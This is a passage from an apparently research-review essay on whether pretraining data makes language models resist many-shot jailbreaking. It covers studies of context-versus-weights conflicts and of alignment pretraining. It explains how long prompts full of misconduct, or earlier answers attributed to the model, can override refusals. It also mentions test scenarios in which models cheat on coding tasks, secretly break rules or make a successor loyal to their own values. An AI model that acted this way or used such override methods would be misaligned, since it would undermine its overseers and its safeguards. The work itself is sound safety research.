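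Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues also found a way to make in-context learning last. They changed the training sequences so that the matching context image was identical to the query, rather than another drawing of the same character. Copying then remained the dominant strategy, and a 12-layer model showed no sign of losing it. If text works the same way, verbatim repetition within a document would encourage lasting copying more than paraphrase does, and a developer who wanted less copying could remove some of the repetition. Nobody in this line of work has tested that on text.

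A strategy like this would make refusals unreliable. If a model recalled its training only when the right answer was already in the prompt, it would have no refusal to retrieve from a prompt full of harmful replies. This would fit the finding that a single refusal at the end of a many-shot prompt restores most refusals. It fits less well with the finding that the same refusal at the start barely helps, so refusal behavior may resemble this strategy only superficially.

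### Memorised sources can still be picked out by the prompt

In another memory-based strategy, the model uses the context to identify which of several familiar sources the text comes from. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied this strategy in two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own probabilities for moving between them.

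A transformer can predict the next state by counting how often each move has occurred so far in the sequence, which works on any chain. It can also identify which of its training chains produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities. The researchers call the first approach generalising and the second memorising. Memorising works after a shorter sequence, but only for chains in the training data.

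When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, the model memorised them. With more chains, it first learned to generalise and memorised them only after further training. The time it took to memorise them grew rapidly with the number of chains, and by the paper's estimate, memorisation would never happen beyond about 7,000.

The lower threshold seems to depend on how quickly the two circuits develop relative to each other. When the researchers slowed the growth of the generalising circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorising easier by telling the model which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. Whichever circuit develops faster reduces the training signal for the other, much as Musat and colleagues found.

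In the memorising models, the second layer averages evidence from the whole sequence into a single internal vector that identifies the chain. Gibson and colleagues took this vector from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the model was reading a sequence from another chain. The model then made predictions for the first chain.

In the character account of many-shot override, the model infers from a prompt full of misconduct which of the characters it already knows is speaking. This resembles memorising more than generalising, because all the knowledge of how the character behaves is in the weights. Pretraining data that pushed a model from copying towards recall might therefore not reduce this kind of override. It could even make the model switch character after fewer examples, since recall needs less evidence. The developer would have to weaken the step in which the model identifies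 the speaker, and none of the manipulations in the image experiments was designed to do that.

### What heavy tails do

The image experiments define rarity by how often each class appears. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025; ICML 2026) looks more broadly at the spread of tasks in pretraining. A task might be a particular linear relationship between two quantities, which the model has to infer from examples. Unusual tasks are still rare under a heavy-tailed distribution, but much less so than under a normal distribution.

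They find that heavy tails help a model to identify an unusual task from its context, but increase the number of training tasks it needs in order to generalise reliably. For an ideal predictor, the average error in identifying a task after T examples is at most about

c · ln(1/π) / T

plus a term that hardly depends on the training distribution. Here π is the density that the training distribution gives to the task, so a lower π means a rarer one, and c is a constant. The table compares ln(1/π) for a normal distribution and for a heavy-tailed one with the same overall spread (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom).

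| Distance of the task from the average, in standard deviations | Normal distribution | Heavy-tailed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.7 |

For a task ten standard deviations from the average, the normal distribution needs about five times as many examples to reduce this part of the bound to the same level. It has a slight advantage when the task is only two standard deviations away.

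Azizian and Hasan confirmed the pattern by training transformers on linear regression. With unlimited new training tasks, models trained on heavy-tailed data did worse on ordinary tasks and better on distant ones. The advantage on distant tasks disappeared when there were only a small number of training tasks. Another experiment used random processes whose past values have a lasting influence. Cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error for the process with the strongest influence but made almost no difference for the one with the weakest.

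"Robustness" in this work means accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, not resistance to the prompt, and for override the two may well conflict. If acting as an assistant that helps with weapons is an unusual task, heavy tails would help the model pick up that behaviour from examples, just as they help it learn a user's unusual file format, and thinning the tails would slow both kinds of learning.

The formula also suggests a limit on what changing coverage can achieve. Making a behaviour 1,000 times rarer in pretraining adds only 6.9 to ln(1/π). The error still falls in proportion to 1/T, so the multiplier changes but the exponent doesn't. Safety training had the same effect in the many-shot experiments. If the training distribution excludes a task completely, the error instead approaches a floor above zero, which resembles raising K in the many-shot power law. But filtering a real corpus would probably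 only make misbehaving characters rarer, not remove them completely.

This comparison is loose because the formula is an upper bound for an ideal predictor and the experiments use numerical tasks. Azizian and Hasan leave text to future work, although they suggest that a long-tailed mixture of domains and tasks would have similar effects on text.

### Evidence from natural text

Ordinary documents contain few lists of questions and answers, so it isn't obvious where a language model would learn to use examples in its context. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes that it learns from pairs of phrases in the same document that follow a similar template. In one example, a passage about infant deaths contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "Infant mortality in 2013". A model can use the first phrase to predict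 that a year will follow "Infant mortality in".

To find such pairs, the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model for one step on an earlier phrase and checked whether this made the last token of a later phrase more probable. A large increase suggested that the phrases followed the same pattern. They replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one, which broke the pattern. Finally, they continued pretraining four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on the altered text.

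They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying a word, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. The table shows how much each kind of damage to the training data reduced accuracy above chance, averaged over the four models.

| What the researchers disrupted | Relative fall in in-context accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1.5% |
| Long-range dependencies other than parallel structures | 17.5% |
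| Parallel structures other than repeated phrases | 37.9% |
| All parallel structures | 51.1% |

Verbatim repetition explains only part of why models learn from context. Disrupting the other parallel structures cut performance on the copying task by 82 percent, even when the researchers left repeated phrases intact. The model evidently applies what it learns from one kind of pattern to others.

The harm from removing parallel structures was mostly limited to in-context learning. After fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, models trained on text without parallel structures did about as well as those trained on text with random damage. For the largest model, the scores were 62.4 and 62.1 percent. This is evidence for the proposal, because a change to natural text weakened in-context learning but left the models able to learn the same tasks through fine-tuning.

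This isn't yet a practical method. Some versions of the data had up to 20 percent of their tokens replaced with random ones, which no developer would want in a training set. The random tokens also teach the model that a familiar pattern is a poor guide to what comes next, so text that merely contained fewer parallel structures might have a much weaker effect. Larger models also lost a smaller share of their accuracy above chance, which fell from 17.3 to 5.1 percentage points in the smallest model and from 38.7 to 24.0 in the largest. Even the largest model is tiny by current standards.

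The parallel phrases were 343 tokens apart on average, in documents cut into pieces of 1,024 tokens. Many-shot prompts can be dozens of times longer, so the experiment can't show whether patterns over such short distances determine how a model responds to the two-hundredth example in a prompt.

### How far do small image classifiers resemble language models?

The small experiments are a fairly good guide to which properties of data matter, but a poor guide to how much they would matter in a large language model. The classifiers contain induction heads like those in language models, and the effects have gone in the same direction across images, numerical tasks and Markov chains. The work on parallel structures supports the same conclusion in natural text. Repetition within documents therefore very likely influences how language models use their context.

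The specific numbers probably don't transfer to other models and datasets. A Zipf exponent of 1 gave the best balance for one model with one set of 12,800 classes, but the best exponent for a text corpus could be quite different.

The fading of in-context learning may not transfer to language models either. In a run of 50 million steps with 1,600 classes, each character was the query at least 31,000 times on average. Language models see a few words that often, but they see most combinations of words only rarely. Singh, Chan and colleagues suggest that the large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies of language may explain why nobody had reported the fading in large language models. They did find it when they replaced the images with word representations from Llama models, but each sequence was still a list of items and labels. I am therefore more confident that heavy repetition strengthens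 memory for particular items than that long training would erode in-context learning as a whole.

The largest gap is between a label and a value, since a refusal has to hold across endlessly varied requests. Making the word "sorry" more common or less bursty would be easy, but it probably wouldn't make refusing more like a memorised label. Showing the same conduct in many different situations would be a closer equivalent, but the evidence from the image experiments is conflicting, because frequent exposure to a class favours memory while variation within it favours the context.

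None of these studies measured a shot exponent for a trained value. They mostly measured whether a model could learn from a handful of examples. A model could lose some of that ability, and increasing a prompt from 100 examples to 1,000 could still override its trained value at the same rate. A more direct test would train several language models on text that differed only in burstiness or parallel structure, give them the same safety training, and compare their many-shot curves.

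## Can training data make a model trust its weights when the context disagrees?

Training data can make a small model favor its weights over its context when the two disagree, at least for facts. In the clearest experiment, corrupting 1 percent of the facts that training documents later repeated changed which source the model used. But later training can reverse the preference, and which source a model uses also depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

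### Fifty thousand invented people

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*. (They are a different team from the Kim and colleagues who studied many-shot attacks.) They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on short biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major. Because the people were invented, the team controlled every fact the model could learn. Each run took four to six hours on one graphics processor, so they could change one property of the text at a time.

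They wrote six differently worded paragraphs about each person, trained the model on five and kept the sixth for testing. There were three tests:

- For recall, the model had to complete a sentence about a person from the training data with no other text to help it.
- For context use, it read a paragraph about a person it had never seen, mixed with paragraphs about two other strangers, and had to complete a sentence about the first.
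- For conflict, it read a paragraph about a person it knew, with the facts swapped for random ones. Parametric preference was the share of answers that matched the training data.

### Repetition, contradiction and skew

A model trained on documents with one paragraph per person learned only to recall facts. It couldn't use a paragraph about someone it hadn't seen in training, so when the context contradicted its training data, it answered from memory.

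Kim and colleagues next put two differently worded paragraphs about each person in the same document. Each document covered three people, and the team shuffled the six paragraphs so that the model had to match each fact to the right name. The model has to predict the first mention of a fact from memory, but it can copy the second from the first. This repetition taught the model to use context and then to recall facts. When a paragraph contradicted a trained fact, though, the model consistently answered from the paragraph, even though it gave the trained answer an average probability of 99.8 percent when no paragraph was present. Strong memory evidently doesn't protect a fact from being overridden if the training documents have never contradicted themselves.

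The team then made the documents slightly unreliable by giving each fact in the first mention a 1 percent chance of being replaced with a random one, while leaving the later mention correct. Each paragraph has four facts, so about 4 percent of these paragraphs contained an error. Early in training the model still followed the context, but it switched to its memory as its recall improved.

Training probably favoured memory because it was slightly more accurate than copying. Copying the first mention now gave the right answer 99 percent of the time, while the fully trained memory gave the right answer a probability of about 99.7 percent. In clean documents, copying is always right, so memory can at best match it.

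By the end of training, the switch had left the model able to answer only 31.5 percent of questions about people it had not seen in training, even though the paragraph in its context contained the answers. Its attention had shifted from the relevant words in the paragraph to the name in the question, which helps the model recall facts it has learned but is useless for unfamiliar people.

A Zipfian distribution, in which a few people appear very often and most appear rarely, largely fixed this. The table shows how accurately models used context about strangers at the end of training.

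| First-mention facts replaced | All people equally common | Zipf exponent of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

The model seems to keep using context because it never learns rare people well enough to do without it. Context use still decayed at a skew exponent of 0.5, and at 2 most people appeared too rarely for the model to develop recall. The model also failed to develop recall when the team raised the number of equally common people to 100,000, apparently because it ran out of capacity.

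The skewed data also led the model to rely on its memory for the most common 5 percent of people while still relying on the context for the rarest 5 percent, which is the division the pretraining proposal requires. In some cases the model followed a false paragraph about a rare person even though it could recall that person's details correctly.

Skewed data didn't make the model trust its weights over the context unless the data also contained contradictions. Kim and colleagues compared two models trained on equally skewed data, one with 1 percent of first mentions altered and one with none. They also scaled the output of the attention heads that contribute most to using the context. The table shows how each model answered when a paragraph contradicted what it had learned about a person who appeared often in training.

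| Strength of the context heads | No contradictions: from memory / from context | 1% contradictions: from memory / from context |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 88% / 7% | 100% / 0% |
| Normal | 20% / 70% | 97% / 2% |
| Doubled | 9% / 82% | 75% / 18% |

With the context at normal strength, the contradictions raised parametric preference from 20 to 97 percent, though they were only a small change. Most of that increase remained when the team doubled the context's influence.

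### Real models, before and after instruction tuning

Repeatedly pretraining a large model to test one statistic would cost too much, so Kim and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Pythia and Olmo, open models whose developers released copies saved throughout pretraining. The team asked these copies for the capitals of real countries, sometimes after a false statement about the capital, and for the capitals of invented countries that only the prompt described.

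Both models learned to use the context before they could reliably recall capitals. Early in training, they gave the false answers stated in the context, but later they increasingly answered from memory. By the end of training, larger Pythia models favored memory more strongly than smaller ones. Pythia also stayed good at using the context for invented countries, as expected if the skew of natural text protects that skill. The team didn't change either model's training data, so they describe the evidence as correlational and can't show that contradictions in web text caused the shift.

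They then tested versions of both models that had been instruction-tuned on Tulu, a public dataset of instructions paired with good replies.

| Answer in a conflict | Pythia-6.9B before | Pythia-6.9B after | Olmo-7B before | Olmo-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 87% | 18% | 55% | 21% |
| From context | 5% | 78% | 39% | 72% |

Pretraining made Pythia strongly favor its weights over the context, but a comparatively short stage of later training reversed that preference. If a developer shaped pretraining data to make a model resist context, later training could undo that resistance too.

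Post-training can also restore a model's preference for memory. Kim and colleagues pretrained their small models on data about 50,000 people for 16,000 steps, then fine-tuned them on data about 1,000 people for 500 steps. A model pretrained without contradictions gained a preference for memory after fine-tuning on contradictory data, especially for facts it was confident about. The effect was stronger when the data contained more contradictions. Fine-tuning on clean data weakened the preference in a model that had been pretrained with contradictions.

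Similar evidence comes from a larger model. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method for models that answer questions using retrieved passages. The researchers varied the share of training passages that were wrong to see how much the training data mattered. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Wrong passages in training | Accuracy with a correct passage | Accuracy with a wrong passage |
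|---|---|---|
| No such training | 65.7% | 13.5% |
| 1% | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 73.8% | 29.3% |
| 50% | 75.1% | 43.9% |

The paper argues that the model learns to recognise unreliable passages rather than just how often passages are wrong, because training with even 1 percent wrong passages helped. That may be partly true, but the gain at 50 percent was about eight times the gain at 1 percent, so frequency matters too. The resistant model did slightly worse on correct passages, scoring 1.2 to 2.5 points lower than one trained on the same mix with a standard reinforcement learning method, though still higher than a model with no such training.

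Given these results, it isn't obvious why a developer should adjust the reliability of context during pretraining if they can do it during post-training, with far less data and no later stage to undo the result.

### Does instruction tuning always favour the context?

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) found that instruction tuning does the opposite. It compared base and tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. When the prompt contained one false sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", the base models followed it 65 to 87 percent of the time and the tuned models 22 to 37 percent. When the same falsehood came in a fluent passage with supporting detail, tuning made little difference, and every model followed it at least 88 percent of the time.

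*Memory vs. Context?* reports that post-training makes some models answer from memory more often and others less often. Averaged over six kinds of fact, post-training reduced the share of answers from memory by 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 family. In the Ministral-3 family, the share rose by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned versions and fell by 5 points in the reasoning versions.

There are at least three possible reasons for the disagreement. One is that the tuning data differ. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that symbol tuning, which fine-tunes a model on examples labelled with arbitrary symbols, restored an ability to follow unusual labels that ordinary instruction tuning had weakened. Because the symbols are arbitrary, the model has to learn from the examples what each label means. Tuning presumably pushes a model towards its context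 when the data reward close attention to the prompt, and towards its memory when they mostly reward correct answers.

The amount of tuning may matter as well. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that reliance on context initially rises during instruction tuning, then falls as tuning continues. Two teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions just because one tuned its model for longer.

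The wording of the test is perhaps the most troubling explanation. After reading a false statement about a country's capital, Qwen3-14B never answered from memory when the prompt used a question-and-answer format. When the prompt ended with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of", it answered from memory 95 percent of the time. *Memory vs. Context?* reports differences nearly as large in other modern models. A single number for parametric preference is hard to interpret if wording can change it that much, and Kim and colleagues' results on Pythia and Olmo come from one style of question.

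Tuning seems to change how much influence existing attention heads have instead of building new ones. Pandere and colleagues identified the heads that matter most when the context conflicts with the weights, and found largely the same ones before and after tuning, in the same late layers. Suppressing the five most important context heads in base Gemma cut its rate of following false sentences by 83 percentage points. Pretraining may therefore determine what these heads can do, with a later stage setting how the model uses them.

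### What the prompt asks the model to do

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that many disagreements in this field arise because researchers compared different situations. One earlier study swapped names in existing passages, which left clues that something was wrong, and found that models kept to their memory about 47 percent of the time. Another used fluent passages written to support the false answer and found that models followed the context about 96 percent of the time.

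The framework separates three regimes. When a model sees only a contradicting document, the document's quality matters most. When the model has already given its own answer, how well it knows the fact matters most. When the prompt specifies which source to use, that instruction matters most.

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, and used 100 questions for the test with explicit instructions. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer from the document.

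| Model | Document alone | After the model gave its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed the document nearly every time. For most of them, this instruction mattered far more than anything else. DeepSeek V3 is an exception, though its figure in the middle column is low partly because some of its replies gave neither answer.

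Once a model had given its own answer, it was less likely to switch to a false one if the fact was well known. Claude switched to the false answer for 95 percent of the most obscure subjects and 72 percent of the most famous. This resembles the difference between common and rare people in Kim and colleagues' experiment, although Claude usually switched even for famous subjects.

Without a document, the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, so deferring to one was often sensible and doesn't show that they were gullible. The prompt in the second test also stated that a new source disagreed, which may have made the model more cautious. Even so, the model's own earlier words made it harder to sway. A many-shot prompt can use the same tendency to override trained values, by filling the context with earlier answers attributed to the model.

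*Task Matters* (2025) adds that a conflict between the context and the weights has little effect on tasks that require hardly any stored knowledge, and much more on tasks that depend on it. A benchmark of simple text-processing tasks could therefore miss the problem.

Facts on which the training data agrees may be easier for context to override than facts on which it varies. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that context readily overrode models' answers about facts that never change, but was less effective for facts that change over time or are in dispute. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted resistance better than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a subject's database entry, but most of those facts were stable,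 such as who directed a film.

The small-model experiment may explain Augenstein's result. Documents about a disputed fact are more likely to contain conflicting statements, so a model learns that an earlier statement is a poor guide to a later one. Documents about a settled fact don't teach it this. Nobody has tested this explanation on real text, but it suggests a risk for values. If every training document endorses honesty and none includes a contrary example, the model may get little training in staying honest when the context contradicts that value.

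Augenstein also warns that artificial datasets exaggerate how often models reject their context. Direct conflicts are rare in passages that real search systems retrieve.

### Why larger models can be both more stubborn and easier to override

When the context contains an isolated false statement, larger models usually rely more on their weights. *Memory vs. Context?* reports this trend across 31 models, although it varies between model families. Facts about common countries also tended to be harder to override than facts about obscure ones, but not in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B, perhaps because their training data included enough text for them to learn about every country well.

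The older literature on flipped labels seems to contradict this. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes giving models 16 examples of each class with the labels reversed, so that positive film reviews were marked "negative" and negative ones "positive". A model that followed the examples would score below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The reversal had little effect on small models. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, then one of OpenAI's larger models, fell from 90.3 percent with correct labels to 22.5 percent with reversed ones, because the examples overrode what it had learned about the words "positive" and "negative" in training.

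Instruction tuning made models worse at following reversed labels. When scored against the original labels, so that lower accuracy meant following the reversed ones more often, Google's PaLM fell as low as 31 percent, while its instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters never learned the reversed meanings from a few examples.

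The two kinds of test probably measure different abilities. When the context contains a false statement about a capital, the model has to rely on a memorized fact over a single sentence, and larger models memorize facts better. Flipped labels require the model to infer a rule from many consistent examples, which larger models also do better. As models grow, they could therefore become more likely to favor their weights over a single false statement, yet easier to override with many examples. Many-shot jailbreaking is much more like the flipped-label test, so the results on isolated facts are less reassuring than they first appear.

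### Longer prompts and longer training windows

Longer prompts can make a model rely more on its weights. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B passages that contradicted the models' trained knowledge, and varied the amount of irrelevant text around those passages. As the irrelevant text grew, both models increasingly answered from their weights.

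Fu and colleagues lengthened the prompt with padding, which made one contradicting passage harder to use. Many-shot jailbreaking lengthens it with more contradicting examples, which weaken trained behaviour, so the two results don't conflict. The effect of padding also varies. *Memory vs. Context?* reports that 128 tokens of text about plant cells, placed between the false statement and the question, raised Pythia-2.8B's rate of false answers from 29 to 93 percent. In the base version of Ministral-3 3B, the same kind of padding lowered the rate by 38.8 percentage points.

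Fu and colleagues also found that one technique helped the models find information in long prompts but made them worse at answering from memory when the prompt was irrelevant or misleading.

Training on long text is different from giving a trained model a long prompt. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) proposes an "Information Abundance Paradox". If useful information is already in the context during training, a model can predict the next token without storing that information in its weights. A model trained this way does well when the context is helpful and badly when it is missing or wrong.

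Researchers pretrained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of long books, changing only the length of the training window, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Accuracy on questions the models had to answer from memory peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens and then declined. Both the gain and the decline disappeared when the researchers kept the sequences long but removed the long-range context, so the cause was the information in the window rather than its length.

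Unlike this experiment, a second one by Uzunoglu and colleagues included conflicts. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or eight were from the relevant subject. Training with more relevant documents improved accuracy when the test documents supported the right answer, but reduced it when they supported a wrong answer or when there were no documents.

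They also found that choosing which layers to update during fine-tuning gave some control over which kind of learning takes place. Smaller Qwen3 models became more vulnerable to misleading documents when only the attention layers were updated, and less vulnerable when only the feed-forward layers were, which process each token separately and seem to store much of a model's knowledge.

The paradox doesn't apply to every task. When models were trained from scratch on small puzzles, putting more examples in the training context made them depend more on those examples for simple operations on bits and strings, but not for arithmetic modulo 10. Models seem to use context instead of memory only when that is the easier way to get the answer.

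Developers need models that use very long contexts well for long coding sessions, but the training that produces this ability may reduce how much the weights contribute. However, the evidence comes from models far smaller than current ones, and the accompanying theorem proves only that a longer context can reduce how much a model needs to store.

### From facts to rules and values

A model learns to rely on its context to the extent that the context was reliable in training. This is the principle most likely to carry over to values, and it isn't specific to birth dates. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) found something similar for rules of action in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small models on 9 million text games in which, for example, a key normally opens a chest but fails one time in five. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never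 works and the player needs another tool.

The models learned how reliable each rule was. For a rule that changed in 5 percent of games, they switched tools 22 percent of the time after one failure and 56 percent after two, within a point of the ideal Bayesian figures of 21 and 57. For a rule that changed in 30 percent of games, they switched sooner. The models responded least to each failure when the rule had appeared rarely in training, the opposite of what the frequency results for facts would suggest.

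Reliability of this kind only delays the switch. By the same Bayesian formula, an ideal player gives up on the key after two failures if the rule changes in 5 percent of games, and after six if it changes in 1 in 10,000. As with the prior odds of a misbehaving character, making the exception 500 times rarer has a small effect: the player needs only four more failures to switch.

The same study gives a reason to act before post-training. Reinforcement learning strengthened rewarded choices only if the model already made them often enough. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it on the standard budget. With four to eight times that budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had appeared in 1 of 232. Similarly, if characters in the pretraining data almost never return to good conduct after a run of bad conduct, the model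 may do so too rarely for reinforcement learning to strengthen the behavior. Developers could avoid this by fine-tuning on written examples first.

The amount of contradiction needed is less likely to carry over from biographies to conduct. One percent was enough for the biographies because each fact had one right answer that the model could learn almost perfectly. Conduct is less predictable. Suppose a model using only its weights can correctly predict, across all the characters in pretraining, that an assistant will refuse a harmful request 90 percent of the time. Its weights would be the better guide only if earlier conduct wrongly predicted later conduct more than 10 percent of the time. At that level of contradiction, Kim and colleagues' model answered only 57.4 percent of questions about strangers from the context, even with skewed data. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that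 protecting a value could reduce ordinary context use much more than protecting a fact would.

The split between common and rare items might not help much either, because an attacker can choose an unusual request, and nothing in the biographies corresponds to a general habit of refusing.

The biography experiment also tested the model against only one false paragraph at a time, whereas the threat to values comes from repetition. *Memory vs. Context?* reports that when the prompt contained two copies of the same false statement about a capital, Pythia models of every size chose the false answer 85 to 97 percent of the time. Four or eight copies brought the rate close to the maximum. A second copy of one sentence was enough to overcome the preference for memory that had grown steadily in these models during pretraining.

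## Are values placed in pretraining data harder to override?

Values placed in pretraining data can make a model behave better on single prompts, and some of the improvement survives later training. None of the main studies measured how override grows with the number of examples in the prompt, so we don't know whether these values are harder to override. Most of their results are also consistent with a change that only lowers the prior odds of misbehaviour, in which case override would take more examples but each example would have as much effect as before.

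### What counts as one occurrence of a value?

In Kim and colleagues' biography experiment, a small model relied on its weights most for the people it had read about most often. Frequency and consistency are easy to define there, because a developer can count the documents that give a person's birth city and how many of them give the wrong one.

Honesty is harder to count because a developer would have to decide whether a shopkeeper who returns extra change belongs in the same class as a chatbot that admits it doesn't know something. Consistency also depends on who is acting. A swindler's lies in a novel are evidence against the honesty of an AI assistant only if the model treats the two characters as similar. The relevant statistic is roughly how often characters like the Assistant behave well in situations like the current one.

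A model can also know a rule without acting on it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They continued pretraining open models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about a charter that such clerks follow, then fine-tuned them on examples that demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. The documents raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19 to 53 percent in the largest model, and from 26 to 37 percent in one with 27 billion parameters. The gains shrank when the documents described those two clauses but never showed a clerk following them. The number of documents that mention a value may therefore matter less than the number of situations in which someone acts on it.

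### Stories about well-behaved AI systems

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on the text about AI in its training data. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The AI systems behave badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

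The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developer's specification or the model's own values. The team wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held back the rest. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
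|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

The model improved even on questions without matching documents, which shows that it hadn't just memorised particular scenarios. But all the questions share a format and a subject, so the test is still fairly similar to the training.

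Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same SFT and DPO. Given a system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on stories of aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on stories of misaligned AI was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Perhaps post-training can suppress a behaviour more easily once the model has learned a clear representation of it.

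The timing made little difference. Adding the documents throughout pretraining gave a misalignment rate of 13.2 percent after post-training, compared with 15.2 percent for adding them only in a short final stage. However, the experiment did not include reinforcement learning, and every test was a single question with two options.

### The same documents in a production-like pipeline

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests part of the same dataset on a model similar to o4-mini. One copy trained on about 340 million tokens of documents about aligned AI, a second on documents about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

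On the two-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the original study. On more realistic chat tests, the two kinds of document mostly had similar effects, and both models trained on them scored at least as well as the model trained without extra documents. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may make a model more attentive to the subject, regardless of how the AI systems in the documents behave. On agentic tests, where the models could cheat on impossible coding tasks or secretly break rules, their average scores didn't differ significantly. Except on the two-choice questions, additional reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the documents did.

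The tests are a likely reason for the weaker result. Documents about AI systems facing dilemmas teach a model how to answer questions about such dilemmas, but a coding task with a broken test looks quite different. The small amount of text probably doesn't explain the weaker result, since Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from about 500 million tokens late in training. Still, OpenAI tried only one kind of document at one stage, with no safety training for the documents to reinforce.

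Baines and colleagues found that very little fine-tuning data can override a motive learned in pretraining. They trained their largest model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew. When the two favoured different crews, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the lowest price cut that rate to 13 percent. In conversation, the model still recited the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

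This is how a changed prior would behave. The ambiguous examples fit both motives, so those 164 were the only evidence about which one the model should follow, and they all favored the same one. The team also varied the amount of midtraining, up to a billion tokens for the largest model, and found that this mattered less than the mix of fine-tuning examples. Training on more documents evidently didn't teach the model to discount contrary evidence. That evidence came through fine-tuning rather than a prompt, so the comparison with many-shot override is only an analogy. Most of the results also come from one training run each.

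Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In a 26-billion-parameter model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without visible reasoning. When the model reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter but still picked the cheaper crew.

Baines and colleagues cite more favourable results from Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that documents about Claude's constitution improved behaviour on unfamiliar agentic tests and that the gains could persist through reinforcement learning. They also cite Cho and colleagues, whose constitutional documents helped in several settings but helped less when a model had to resist active pressure. An in-context override is a form of active pressure, so this weaker effect is a bad sign for the pretraining proposal.

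### Why training only on safe text can backfire

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Pretraining* that removing bad behaviour from the data made models with 1.7 billion parameters less safe. This simpler approach is meant to leave no bad characters for a prompt to bring out. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and compared several training sets. After pretraining, each model had ordinary safety training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to make models refuse less often. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the fine-tuning.

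| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten versions of unsafe documents added | 33.6% |
| Conversations with refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added as well | 20.0% |

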